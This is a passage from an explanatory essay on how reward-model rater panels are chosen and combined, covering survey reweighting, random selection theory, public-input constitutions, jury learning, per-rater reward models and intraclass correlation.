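People already think about many human jobs this way. Suppose the parents at a school belong to several religions, and each would like the teacher to promote theirs. If the school simply counted preferences, the teacher would promote the largest religion. But all the parents might accept a rule that teachers don't promote any religion, because each would prefer that to the risk of the teacher promoting someone else's. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly proposes that principles for AI should come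 from a fair process of social deliberation and may vary with the practice and with local customs.

For a reward model, this would change the question that raters answer. They would no longer say which response they like better, but which one better meets a standard that others had agreed on. The choice of raters would matter less if the standard were as precise as LMCA's rubric. (LMCA's creators wrote that rubric themselves, however, and negotiated it with nobody outside.)

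People agree most easily on vague standards. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial differences over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia had little part in them. If the standard is only that an assistant should be fair, each rater has to decide what fairness requires, and the panel's membership matters as much as before.

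### Reweighting a small panel

Suppose the developer settles on the public of a country where half the adults are graduates, and has ten raters, of whom eight are graduates. The usual repair is to give each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the public divided by its share of the panel:

$$w_{\text{graduate}} = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625, \qquad w_{\text{non-graduate}} = \frac{0.5}{0.2} = 2.5$$

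The eight graduates now have a total weight of 5, and so do the two non-graduates.

Weighting can reverse the preference the reward model learns. Suppose six of the eight graduates prefer direct answers to hedged ones, and both non-graduates prefer hedged ones. Support for direct answers is 60% without weights and 37.5% with them, so the Bradley–Terry gap in their favour changes from 0.41 to −0.51.

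The correction has a price. Survey statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, a formula due to Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10^2}{8 \times 0.625^2 + 2 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{100}{15.625} = 6.4$$

The ten raters now give about as much precision as 6.4 equally weighted raters, because each non-graduate has a quarter of the total weight. If one non-graduate had preferred direct answers, support would have been 62.5% instead of 37.5%, and the reward model would have learned the opposite preference.

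A developer who knows the relevant groups in advance can avoid the loss by stratified selection, recruiting five raters from each group so that every weight is 1. This is better than weighting an existing panel, but it is only possible before the panel is chosen.

A developer can combine these weights with the earlier correction for prolific raters. If rater $i$ made the $n_i$ comparisons in the set $D_i$, the training loss becomes

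$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i} \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D_i} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

The dataset then has to record each rater's group and which comparisons they made. PRISM, a large collection of chatbot ratings, records both.

Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the panel. Suppose three groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the public, and 60%, 50% and 0% of their members, respectively, prefer direct answers. Overall support is 44%. If the panel has nobody from the smallest group, any weighting of the other two will give a figure between 50% and 60%. The missing group's weight can't be calculated because the formula would divide by zero, and the panel has no judgments from that group to apply a weight to.

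Weights also can't make two people typical of half a country. Non-graduates who sign up to rate AI outputs may differ from other non-graduates in many ways, and a higher weight magnifies those differences. Finer groups make this worse. Two sexes, three age bands and two levels of education give twelve groups, so a panel of ten leaves at least two empty. Wu and Bodhwani describe the same trade-off in large surveys, where narrower groups can reveal differences that an average hides but have fewer respondents.

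They also show that a model can match the public as a whole and still be wrong about every group within it. In their example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, but the model predicts the reverse. Its overall figure of 50% is right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. A pooled reward model couldn't match both groups because it gives each response a single score. Jury learning tries to get around this by predicting each rater's judgment separately.

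### What random selection guarantees

Developers often don't know which groups matter, but they don't need to if they select the panel at random and everyone in the constituency has the same chance of a seat. Citizens' assemblies work roughly like this. In the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018, 99 randomly selected people considered abortion and other questions, and a national referendum on abortion followed.

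Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, worked out how many people such a panel needs. They treat people and options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. An option's social cost is the sum of its distances from everyone in the population. The panel chooses the option with the lowest total distance from its own members. The distortion of a method for selecting the panel is the worst-case ratio of the expected social cost of the panel's choice to the lowest possible social cost, so the best possible distortion is 1.

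For $m$ options and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they prove that a uniformly random panel has a distortion of at most $1+\varepsilon$ if its size is

$$k = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The required panel size doesn't depend on the size of the population, so the same number of people will do for a town or a continent. Doubling the number of options adds a fixed number of seats, but halving the tolerance roughly quadruples the panel. There is also a proof that no other way of selecting panels can do much better.

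The theorem does not guarantee a result this good for a panel of five. With two options and a tolerance of 1, which allows the panel's choice to have twice the minimum cost, the constants in the proof give a panel of 72. With a tolerance of 0.5, they give 318. These sizes are sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

A weaker result holds for very small panels. If everyone has an equal chance of a seat, the distortion is at most 3, even for a panel of one and with any number of options. A panel chosen by a fixed rule can do worse, and a developer who always hires the same few experts is using something like a fixed rule. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a case in which every panelist is at distance 3 from option B and very slightly closer to option A, while everyone else is at distance 1 from B and almost 5 from A. The panel chooses A. When the panel is a tiny part of the population,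 the population's total distance from A is nearly five times its total distance from B.

The guarantees for random panels are averages over all possible draws, and a single draw can do much worse. If 3 people in 1,000 want A and the other 997 want B, a panel of those three will choose A at 332 times the minimum cost. The chance of drawing them is only about one in 166 million, but milder failures are more likely. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore also study Fair Greedy Capture, a method that repeatedly finds a cluster of similar people and draws one of them at random. With at least three seats, no panel it can produce has a cost above 127 times the minimum. That guarantee is weak, but it doesn't get worse as the population grows. On survey data from Austria and the United States, the method did consistently better than uniform selection. It requires knowing how similar people are, which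 the researchers estimated from characteristics such as sex and education.

Applying this theory to reward models takes some care, because it assumes that the panel finds the option that is best for its members overall, given how much each of them cares. Pairwise comparisons record only which response a rater prefers, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A language model can also produce an effectively unlimited number of responses, which makes a formula based on the number of options hard to use. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to some choices with infinitely many options, such as dividing a budget among projects. For budgets, the panel has to grow slightly faster than $1/\varepsilon^2$ and in proportion to the number of projects. The paper also allows for panels that only come close to their own best choice,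 since real panels run out of time and their members may bargain.

The biggest gap is probably recruitment. The theorems require a random draw from the whole constituency, but people can refuse. Organisers of citizens' assemblies typically choose from the invited people who agree to take part, and use quotas to correct for the skew this causes. A random draw from a vendor's list of therapists samples only those who do rating work on the side, and they may be rather different from therapists in general.

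Raters who think of themselves as representatives may also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves a 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest score would make the average 5, but a 0 would bring it down to 4, closer to the rater's own view. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way. One rater's score moves the average more on a small panel than on a large one.

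### Attempts to use public input

AI companies' best-known experiments with public input have been about written principles, and none used a small expert panel. Anthropic's constitutional AI method makes it practical to train a model on such principles. People write a list of them, called a constitution, and a language model judges which of two responses fits the list better. Those judgments train the reward model, so a page of text replaces many thousands of human comparisons, and whoever writes it has the influence that raters would otherwise have. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors admitted choosing their first principles in a fairly ad hoc way. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes the complaint that companies' choices of principles are still often opaque and lack enough public input.

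*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write a constitution for an AI model. About 1,000 American adults, recruited to resemble the country's population, proposed principles on an online platform and voted on one another's proposals. The team trained one model on a constitution made from the statements with broad support, and another on a constitution written by Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

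So public input need not make a model worse. It is harder to say whether the participants got the model they wanted. The team still decided which statements to keep and how to word them, and a language model then interpreted them. All the participants were American, while the users of such a model could be anywhere.

OpenAI has consulted people about its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The company began with pilot studies, mentioned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how OpenAI's models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't.

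If Caragiannis and colleagues are right, whether a thousand people can represent the world depends less on their number than on how OpenAI recruited them. A more serious limitation than the panel's size is that the participants only gave advice, and OpenAI decided which of their disagreements to act on. This falls short of Gabriel's standard, which is that people endorse the rules they live under.

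Consultations also go out of date. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The people surveyed in 2025 were asked about an earlier Spec, so their agreement can't be assumed to extend to the new version. People's values change too. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated a society in which everyone has an AI assistant that models their values and pulls them back toward the ones they used to hold. When circumstances changed, a strong and constant pull could keep people from adapting. The simulation is highly simplified, but it gives a reason to consult people more than once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as something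 the company is still investing in.

### Competence, cost and the boundary

If a representative panel were persuaded by the wrong critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, a reward model trained on its ratings would accurately reflect the public's judgment but would score logical arguments badly.

One reply is that a diverse group makes better judgments. Conitzer and colleagues expect broad input to be more accurate on questions of fact, because it is less likely that everyone will miss something important. But Baum points out that saying a crowd gets better results requires a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, and the reason for consulting the public was to avoid such a standard. A developer who recruits a diverse panel because it will score responses more accurately has adopted the view that the best judges should decide, and believes that a diverse group judges best.

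A stronger reply is to divide the decisions between the panel and the wider group. Gabriel discusses a proposal to delegate low-level rules while requiring wider endorsement for the "constitution" that sets an AI system's basic goals. For the chatbot that talks to people in distress, patients and the public could decide how far it should respect a user's wish to be left alone, and psychiatrists could judge which replies make suicide more likely. The psychiatrists would be delegates, with instructions the public could read and change.

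This works only to the extent that values can be separated from expertise, and in a single overall score they often can't be. Scoring the critique about the missing legs, for example, took both philosophical skill and a view of what freedom is. The public could have told LMCA's raters how to score it only by first settling a long-running dispute in political philosophy. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether more experienced raters should have more votes. Ordinary democratic rules forbid this, but the researchers aren't sure those rules should apply to training AI.

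Members of the public can also learn. Brustle and colleagues adopt the political scientist James Fishkin's idea that an assembly should decide as the whole population would if it had deliberated. A rater who compares two responses alone in a few minutes does not deliberate, so even a perfectly representative panel of such raters would capture only what the public thinks before it has studied the question.

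Deliberation takes a lot of time, but broadening the panel need not add any judging time. At ten minutes each, three judgments on each of a thousand items take 500 hours, whether five people do the work or a hundred. With a hundred raters, each does 30 judgments in five hours. Finding and preparing the raters does take longer with a larger panel. If each needs five hours of training, that adds 500 hours for a hundred raters and 25 for five. The main obstacle in expert fields is that a hundred qualified people may not be available. Each item would also still have only three judgments, so the reward model would have to learn the group's preferences from patterns across many items.

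The hardest objection is Baum's argument that a consultation can't settle its own membership, because somebody has to decide who takes part before it starts. In many countries, for example, women got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Leaving out children under 15 would exclude about a quarter of the world's people. Future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and nobody can survey them. People might also try to change the group to change the result, a danger Baum discusses in a later paper, GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He concludes that designers can't escape ethical choices by handing them to society, which weakens the case for doing so.

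Baum is right that the choice is unavoidable, but a developer who prefers experts also has to make it, because somebody has to pick the experts. Baum notes that designers who build in their own ethical views face similar questions about whose interests count. A developer who names a constituency at least gives outsiders a claim they can check. If the developer says its raters represent a country's psychiatrists, any psychiatrist can point out that none of the raters treats children.

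## The view that raters should be modelled separately

Panel members will sometimes disagree, whether the developer chose them for their skill or to stand in for the public. If the developer pools their judgments, the training procedure determines whose judgments prevail. A third view holds that developers should instead record who gave each judgment, model each rater separately, and then decide openly how much each modelled judgment counts.

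*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of what can happen when raters are not modelled separately. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most of the customers are well off and prefer answers that are not about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about income, so it learns that answers about the grant are unhelpful, and the chatbot gives fewer of them. Without anyone at the company having decided that the trade-off is worthwhile, well-off students gain a little, while poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

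Pooling can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. It ranks responses roughly as a Borda count would, so a rater can help a favourite by placing its main rival last, even if the rater considers the rival second best.

In principle, modelling raters separately loses nothing. With the three ethicists, separate models would show one in favour of direct answers and two against. The developer could still give the prolific one 70% of the weight, as pooling does, but would have to do so on purpose. It could also give each ethicist one vote, or let the medical ethics specialist decide medical cases, and it could change the rule later without collecting new ratings.

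### What pooling does to disagreement

A pooled reward model might at least indicate where raters disagreed. If raters split evenly between two responses, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap in reward is zero, so small gaps should mark contested pairs.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how often raters disagree about which of two chatbot responses is better. It used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which both draw on large pools of raters rather than small expert panels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. Raters disagreed on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreement didn't look like carelessness. When the researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, the length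 of the responses played a part in about four in ten, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% on MultiPref and 24% on HelpSteer2.

The study's reward models, which were small ones from 2024, scored the two responses in a contested pair about as far apart as those in a pair raters agreed on, even when trained on every rater's label. One model predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale. The average gap between its scores was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better response, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Using the size of the gap to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Training a policy on such scores would push it toward one side of a contested question nearly as hard as toward an answer everyone likes.

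Zhang and colleagues had the model predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for each response instead of a single score. A high variance means that raters are likely to disagree about the response. This change raised the detection of contested pairs on MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the model was just as good at predicting which response raters preferred. But the variance doesn't identify who is on each side, and a developer who wants to side with the specialists needs to know that.

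*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that picking a single winner can also hide agreement. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to prompts on local topics. Three people saw each prompt, and each could accept as many of its three responses as they liked. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted two or more responses. A procedure that keeps only the most popular response would drop the rest.

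That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If every judgment had been independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses accepted by a majority. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they fall into groups that need separate models. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and one trained on everyone's judgments together could give several responses high scores.

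In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, but all 60 of their raters were simulated: 20 preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single model trained on all the raters together predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a model on each, accuracy rose to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

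The pooled model did worse than chance, so it can't have been much of a compromise between the groups. It was a simple logistic regression on fixed representations of the text, and a language model might have done better with the same data. The simulation shows that pooling can fail badly when groups want opposite things, but the researchers built in that conflict, so the result doesn't tell us how often real raters are this divided.

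### Jury learning

The best-known method for modelling raters separately is jury learning, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues developed to detect toxic comments online (*Jury Learning*, 2022). It produces a classifier, not a reward model, but the same steps could be used to score AI responses.

First, a model learns to predict how each rater would label a comment that none of them has seen. Gordon and colleagues trained theirs on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. Most of the 17,280 raters had rated only about 20 comments, so the model also uses ratings from similar raters, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like from the tastes of other customers. It combines representations of the comment, the rater and the groups the rater belongs to.

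The developer then specifies a jury, either by describing its seats, such as six for women and six for men, or by naming particular people. The system fills the seats at random with raters who fit the description, predicts each juror's score and takes the average. It repeats this 100 times with different jurors and reports the median of the averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect. If the task is a yes-or-no decision, the jurors vote instead.

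Finally, the developer can inspect other juries, including the one that reverses the verdict by changing the fewest seats. Suppose a comment is removed as toxic if the jury's average rating is above 1, and the model predicts ratings of 0.8 for jurors from one group and 1.5 for jurors from another. With nine seats for the first group and three for the second, the average is 0.975 and the comment stays up. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.03 and the comment is removed, so the developer can see that the verdict depends on a single seat.

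The jury model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard pooled classifier was off by 0.90, and a version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling raters individually. The pooled classifier's error was highest for Black raters, at 1.12, and the jury model reduced it to 0.65.

In a field evaluation, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for an imaginary platform, of which the researchers could analyse 16. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the dataset. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive than the rest, with two randomly chosen raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

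Some of that 14% probably comes from the jury model being more accurate than the standard classifier, rather than from who was on the juries. Even when both predicted the average score of the same ten raters, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the classifier's was 0.41. Isolating the effect of the moderators' choices would require running the jury model twice, once with their juries and once with jurors drawn at random from the whole dataset.

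### Strict and generous raters

Some raters differ mainly in how they use the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, keeps a single pooled reward model and adds a small correction for each person. If $\hat r(x_{ji})$ is the reward model's score for the $i$-th response that rater $j$ saw, the rater's own score is

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how far the rater spreads scores out, the offset $\beta_j$ describes how generous the rater is, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise. A few ratings give only a rough idea of someone's slope and offset, so the method pulls each estimate toward the average for all raters. This is called shrinkage. For the offset, the formula is

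$$\hat\beta_j = \omega_j\,\hat\beta_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\,\beta_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true offsets between raters, and $V_j$ is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate.

Suppose the average offset is 0 on a 100-point scale, true offsets have a variance of 100, and single ratings have a noise variance of 400. A new rater's first five scores average 20 points below the reward model's predictions. Then $V_j = 400/5 = 80$ and $\omega_j = 100/180 \approx 0.56$, so the method treats the rater as about 11 points stricter than average. With the same 20-point gap, the estimate would be 4 points after one rating and about 17 points after twenty, when $\omega_j$ is 0.83.

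Raj tested the method on 1,394 people from PRISM, who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which capture how strictly each person scores. The method needed about five ratings per person to beat the pooled model, and with about three it did worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of the people, and Raj warns that people with unusual scales and few ratings may be worse off. Demographics could not replace the offsets, because only gender, of six characteristics including age, education and politics, was reliably linked to them, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

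This correction is useful when raters score different items, because a response scored by a strict rater would otherwise look worse than it is. But it can't represent a real difference in judgment, because it never changes which response the model expects a rater to prefer, as long as that rater's slope is positive. If one ethicist likes direct answers and another likes hedged ones, the model will predict the same ranking for both.

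### Shared features with individual weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, let the rankings differ as well. Their model describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ that is the same for everybody, and gives each person $h$ their own weights $\mathbf{w}_h$:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), \mathbf{w}_h \rangle = \sum_k w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

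In a simple example with only two features, directness and detail, one answer has the values 1 and 0.2, and the other has 0 and 1. An ethicist with weights of 2 and 1 scores the answers 2.2 and 1, and so prefers the direct one. A colleague with weights of −1 and 1 scores them −0.8 and 1, and so prefers the detailed one. In practice the model learns its own features during training, and they aren't labelled.

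All the raters' comparisons help to train the features, so no single rater has to supply enough data for a whole reward model. For a new person, the system keeps the features fixed and learns only the weights. In the main experiments, about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt to a new user, but those users were synthetic. Each one liked or disliked 13 properties that a program could compute, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. In a more realistic test, other reward models trained on real people's preferences stood in for the raters. The method matched or beat a pooled model in most cases.

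Barreto and colleagues also tried training the features in the usual pooled way and fitting individual weights afterwards, but this did no better than the pooled model without individual weights. A developer who has discarded the raters' identities may therefore be unable to make up for it later by asking each user a few questions.

### Grouping raters by their values

A developer could model groups of raters instead of every individual, and a jury's seats are often assigned by group anyway. The groupings that matter may not be the obvious ones of age, sex and politics.

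Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. To form clusters, the researchers took 100 profiles as candidates and looked for the small set $C$ that minimised

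$$\sum_i \min_{v \in C} L(i,v)$$

where $L(i,v)$ is the loss from predicting rater $i$'s ratings with profile $v$. In other words, each rater joins the profile that fits them best, and the search looks for the profiles that fit everyone best overall.

The clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping on all three large datasets where the researchers could compare them. Two clusters beat grouping by country for the toxicity of chatbot conversations, four beat grouping by religiosity for hate speech, and four beat grouping by political ideology for an American opinion survey. None of these datasets came from expert panels. In the survey, the clusters largely corresponded to liberals and conservatives, but in the toxicity data they cut across every demographic group. A panel balanced by age, sex and country could therefore still consist entirely of people who are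 hard to offend.

The comparison does favour the clusters, because the method groups people by their past ratings, which are naturally a good guide to their future ones. Demographics also did well in one case, the opinion survey, where knowing all of a person's demographic characteristics was more useful than knowing their value profile.

### With only a few experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from large pools of raters or from simulations. The closest thing to a test on a small expert panel is by Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, who wanted to generate research ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 AI-written ideas, and the team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings. It then tested both models on pairs of ideas from requests held out of training:

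| Whose ratings the model had to predict | Model trained on PhD 1 | Model trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% correct | 74.7% correct |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% correct | 80.0% correct |

Each researcher's own model did better, by 2 points in one case and 5 in the other. The researchers evidently had somewhat different tastes, but most of what a model learned from one also applied to the other. Gu and colleagues didn't train a model on both researchers' ratings together, so it isn't clear that separate models beat a pooled one even here. When they used the reward models to train policies, one researcher preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Both results could easily be luck. Only AI judges compared one rater's policy with another's.

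Separate models also take more of the experts' time. Three experts who pool their judgments can divide a thousand items between them, but if each is to have a separate model, each may have to rate most of the thousand. Sharing features between the models reduces this extra work, but the work is worthwhile only if the experts differ. *PrefMoE* (2026) tested a reward model that sends different patterns of preference to different subnetworks. That model had almost no advantage over a single-encoder model when there were ten raters, whose preferences were fairly alike, but a large advantage when there were a hundred. A panel of three has less room for variety, though its members could still be sharply divided.

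Nor can three experts reveal a viewpoint that none of them holds. Barreto and colleagues' theory makes this precise. Suppose $m$ raters, drawn at random from a population, each judge $n$ examples. With probability $1-\delta$, a given model's average loss on their data differs from its average loss across the population by at most

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

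where $W$ is how much the loss varies from example to example for the same person, and $B$ is how much its average varies between people. More examples per rater shrink $W/n$ but do nothing to $B$, so some uncertainty remains however long the same experts work. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is lowest when every judgment comes from a different rater, which is the opposite of how expert panels work. With three raters and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.82 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1, even if $W$ and $B$ are both zero. The true difference may be much smaller, but the theory guarantees almost nothing.

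Shrinkage is also difficult with very few raters. Raj's main theorem assumes at least four, and the method has to estimate the variance of offsets among raters in general. With three raters whose offsets follow a normal distribution, the standard error of that estimate is as large as the variance itself.

Someone who favours separate models can reply that pooling three experts into one model adds no information about the absent viewpoints and makes their absence harder to notice. A developer with three named models can at least see that there are only three. Someone who wants the model to follow these particular experts, not the population they came from, can ignore $B$.

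### Imaginary jurors

Each juror in jury learning is a prediction of how a real person would rate, and that person may disagree with it. An average error of 0.61 is large on a scale from 0 to 4. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether simulated raters could predict which items real raters would agree on. The simulation explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement, though agreement was hard to measure with only about five real raters per item. Taking the median of many juries protects against a few bad predictions, but not against a model that misjudges most jurors in the same direction.

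On an expert panel, the developer can check the models' predictions simply by asking the experts. If the models of three philosophers disagree about a critique, the developer can show it to the philosophers and see whether they disagree too. This is practical only for a sample of cases, but wrong predictions matter most in contested cases. Gordon and colleagues similarly recommend checking accuracy for each group and involving the people concerned in audits. They also worry that a model of a rater may expose the rater's private views. Removing names does little to help when the panel has three members and everyone in the field knows who they are.

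A faithful model of a rater will also reproduce that rater's mistakes. Cooper and her colleagues changed many of their ratings after reviewing them, and a model trained on the first ratings would have learned the mistakes as if they were opinions. Modelling raters separately preserves differences in their standards, such as those among psychiatrists rating AI replies, but it doesn't distinguish those differences from mistakes. Raters would do well to review their ratings before a model is trained on them.

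### Who picks the jury

Some disagreements don't require choosing one preference over another. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A pooled system can please the 51% every time, or please everyone about half the time, but a system with individual weights can give each user the answer they like. This works well for disagreements about length or format, which are common, but less well when the answer affects other people. Whether a chatbot should urge a distressed user to call for help can't depend only on that user's taste, so somebody has to choose a jury of raters to decide.

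The tools also make it easy for a developer to compare the verdicts of many juries and pick the jury whose verdicts are most convenient. Gordon and colleagues accept that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group or fill the seats with bigots. A company might also blame an unpopular decision on a jury that it designed itself.

They propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They compare this to the Batson challenge in American courts, in which one side objects that the other has removed a juror for a forbidden reason, such as race. A user who thinks a chatbot is too hard on poor people could look up who sits on its jury, add some people who have been poor, and see whether the scores change. With a pooled model, the user could only complain. The company would still choose the final jury, so Baum's problem of who decides who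 decides remains. But people could see and dispute that choice, and the company would find it much harder to rig the jury if it had to name the members before seeing their verdicts.

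## How to measure what depends on the panel's membership

A dispute over who sits on a panel has little practical importance if any other panel would have produced nearly the same scores. Researchers can learn a good deal about this from the ratings alone, by measuring how much raters agree and what changes when some of them are left out. A more direct but much more expensive test is to train a reward model on each of several panels and compare the results.

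### What goes into a rating

Suppose rater $j$ scores response $i$. A standard way to analyse the score $x_{ij}$ is to split it into five parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + (sr)_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $s_i$ is how far raters in general score this response above or below that average, and $r_j$ is the rater's leniency. The term $(sr)_{ij}$, called the rater-by-item interaction, is this rater's particular liking or dislike for this response. The term $e_{ij}$ is error, which would probably differ if the same rater scored the response again. On a scale from 1 to 5 with an average of 3, a good response (+1) might go to a strict rater (−0.5) who dislikes its tone (−1) and misreads a sentence in its favour (+0.5). Its rating would be 3.

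A rater's leniency distorts numerical scores but cancels out in comparisons, because it raises or lowers both responses equally. Interaction between rater and response is more serious because it can reverse a rater's preference, and averaging repeated judgments by the same person doesn't remove it.

Raters usually score each item only once, which makes it impossible to separate rater-item interaction from error. The version of the model in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* therefore combines the two. Repeat judgments can separate them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judge 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three categories. Each specialist saw 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Two specialists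 with identical tastes and equally frequent slips would agree with each other about as often as each agrees with themselves. If they agree less often, their tastes probably differ.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance between items, $\sigma_r^2$ the variance in leniency, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance from interaction and error together. The ICC for one rater, and for the average of $k$ raters, is

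$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + (\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k}$$

This version measures absolute agreement. Researchers who care only about the order of the items use a consistency version, which leaves out $\sigma_r^2$. The two can be far apart:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
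| Rater A | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The raters order the responses identically, so the consistency ICC is 1. But the variance between raters is 2 and the variance between responses is only 0.33, so the ICC for absolute agreement is $0.33/2.33 \approx 0.14$. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same preferences from either rater.

The gap between consistency and absolute agreement also appears in real data. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) tested how well AI judges matched human experts' ratings of replies in mental health conversations. For empathy and helpfulness, the ICCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 for consistency but from 0.29 to 0.74 for absolute agreement. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret if its type isn't reported.

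Researchers also have to decide whether to treat the raters as a sample from a larger population. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains that ICC(2,1) treats them as a random draw from such a population, while ICC(3,1) treats them as the only raters of interest. A developer who wants a model to follow three particular philosophers can use ICC(3,1). If the three are meant to stand in for their profession, the developer needs ICC(2,1) and some reason to think that they resemble a random draw from it.

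The ICC depends on the items as well as the raters. If $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are both 1 and leniency doesn't vary, the ICC is 0.5. If the same raters score items that are twice as spread out, $\sigma_s^2$ is 4 and the ICC is 0.8. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used a mix of good, medium and poor paintings, which makes agreement easier. If a reward model has to choose among several decent answers from one policy, the task is harder, and raters who agreed well on a varied test set may agree much less on those answers.

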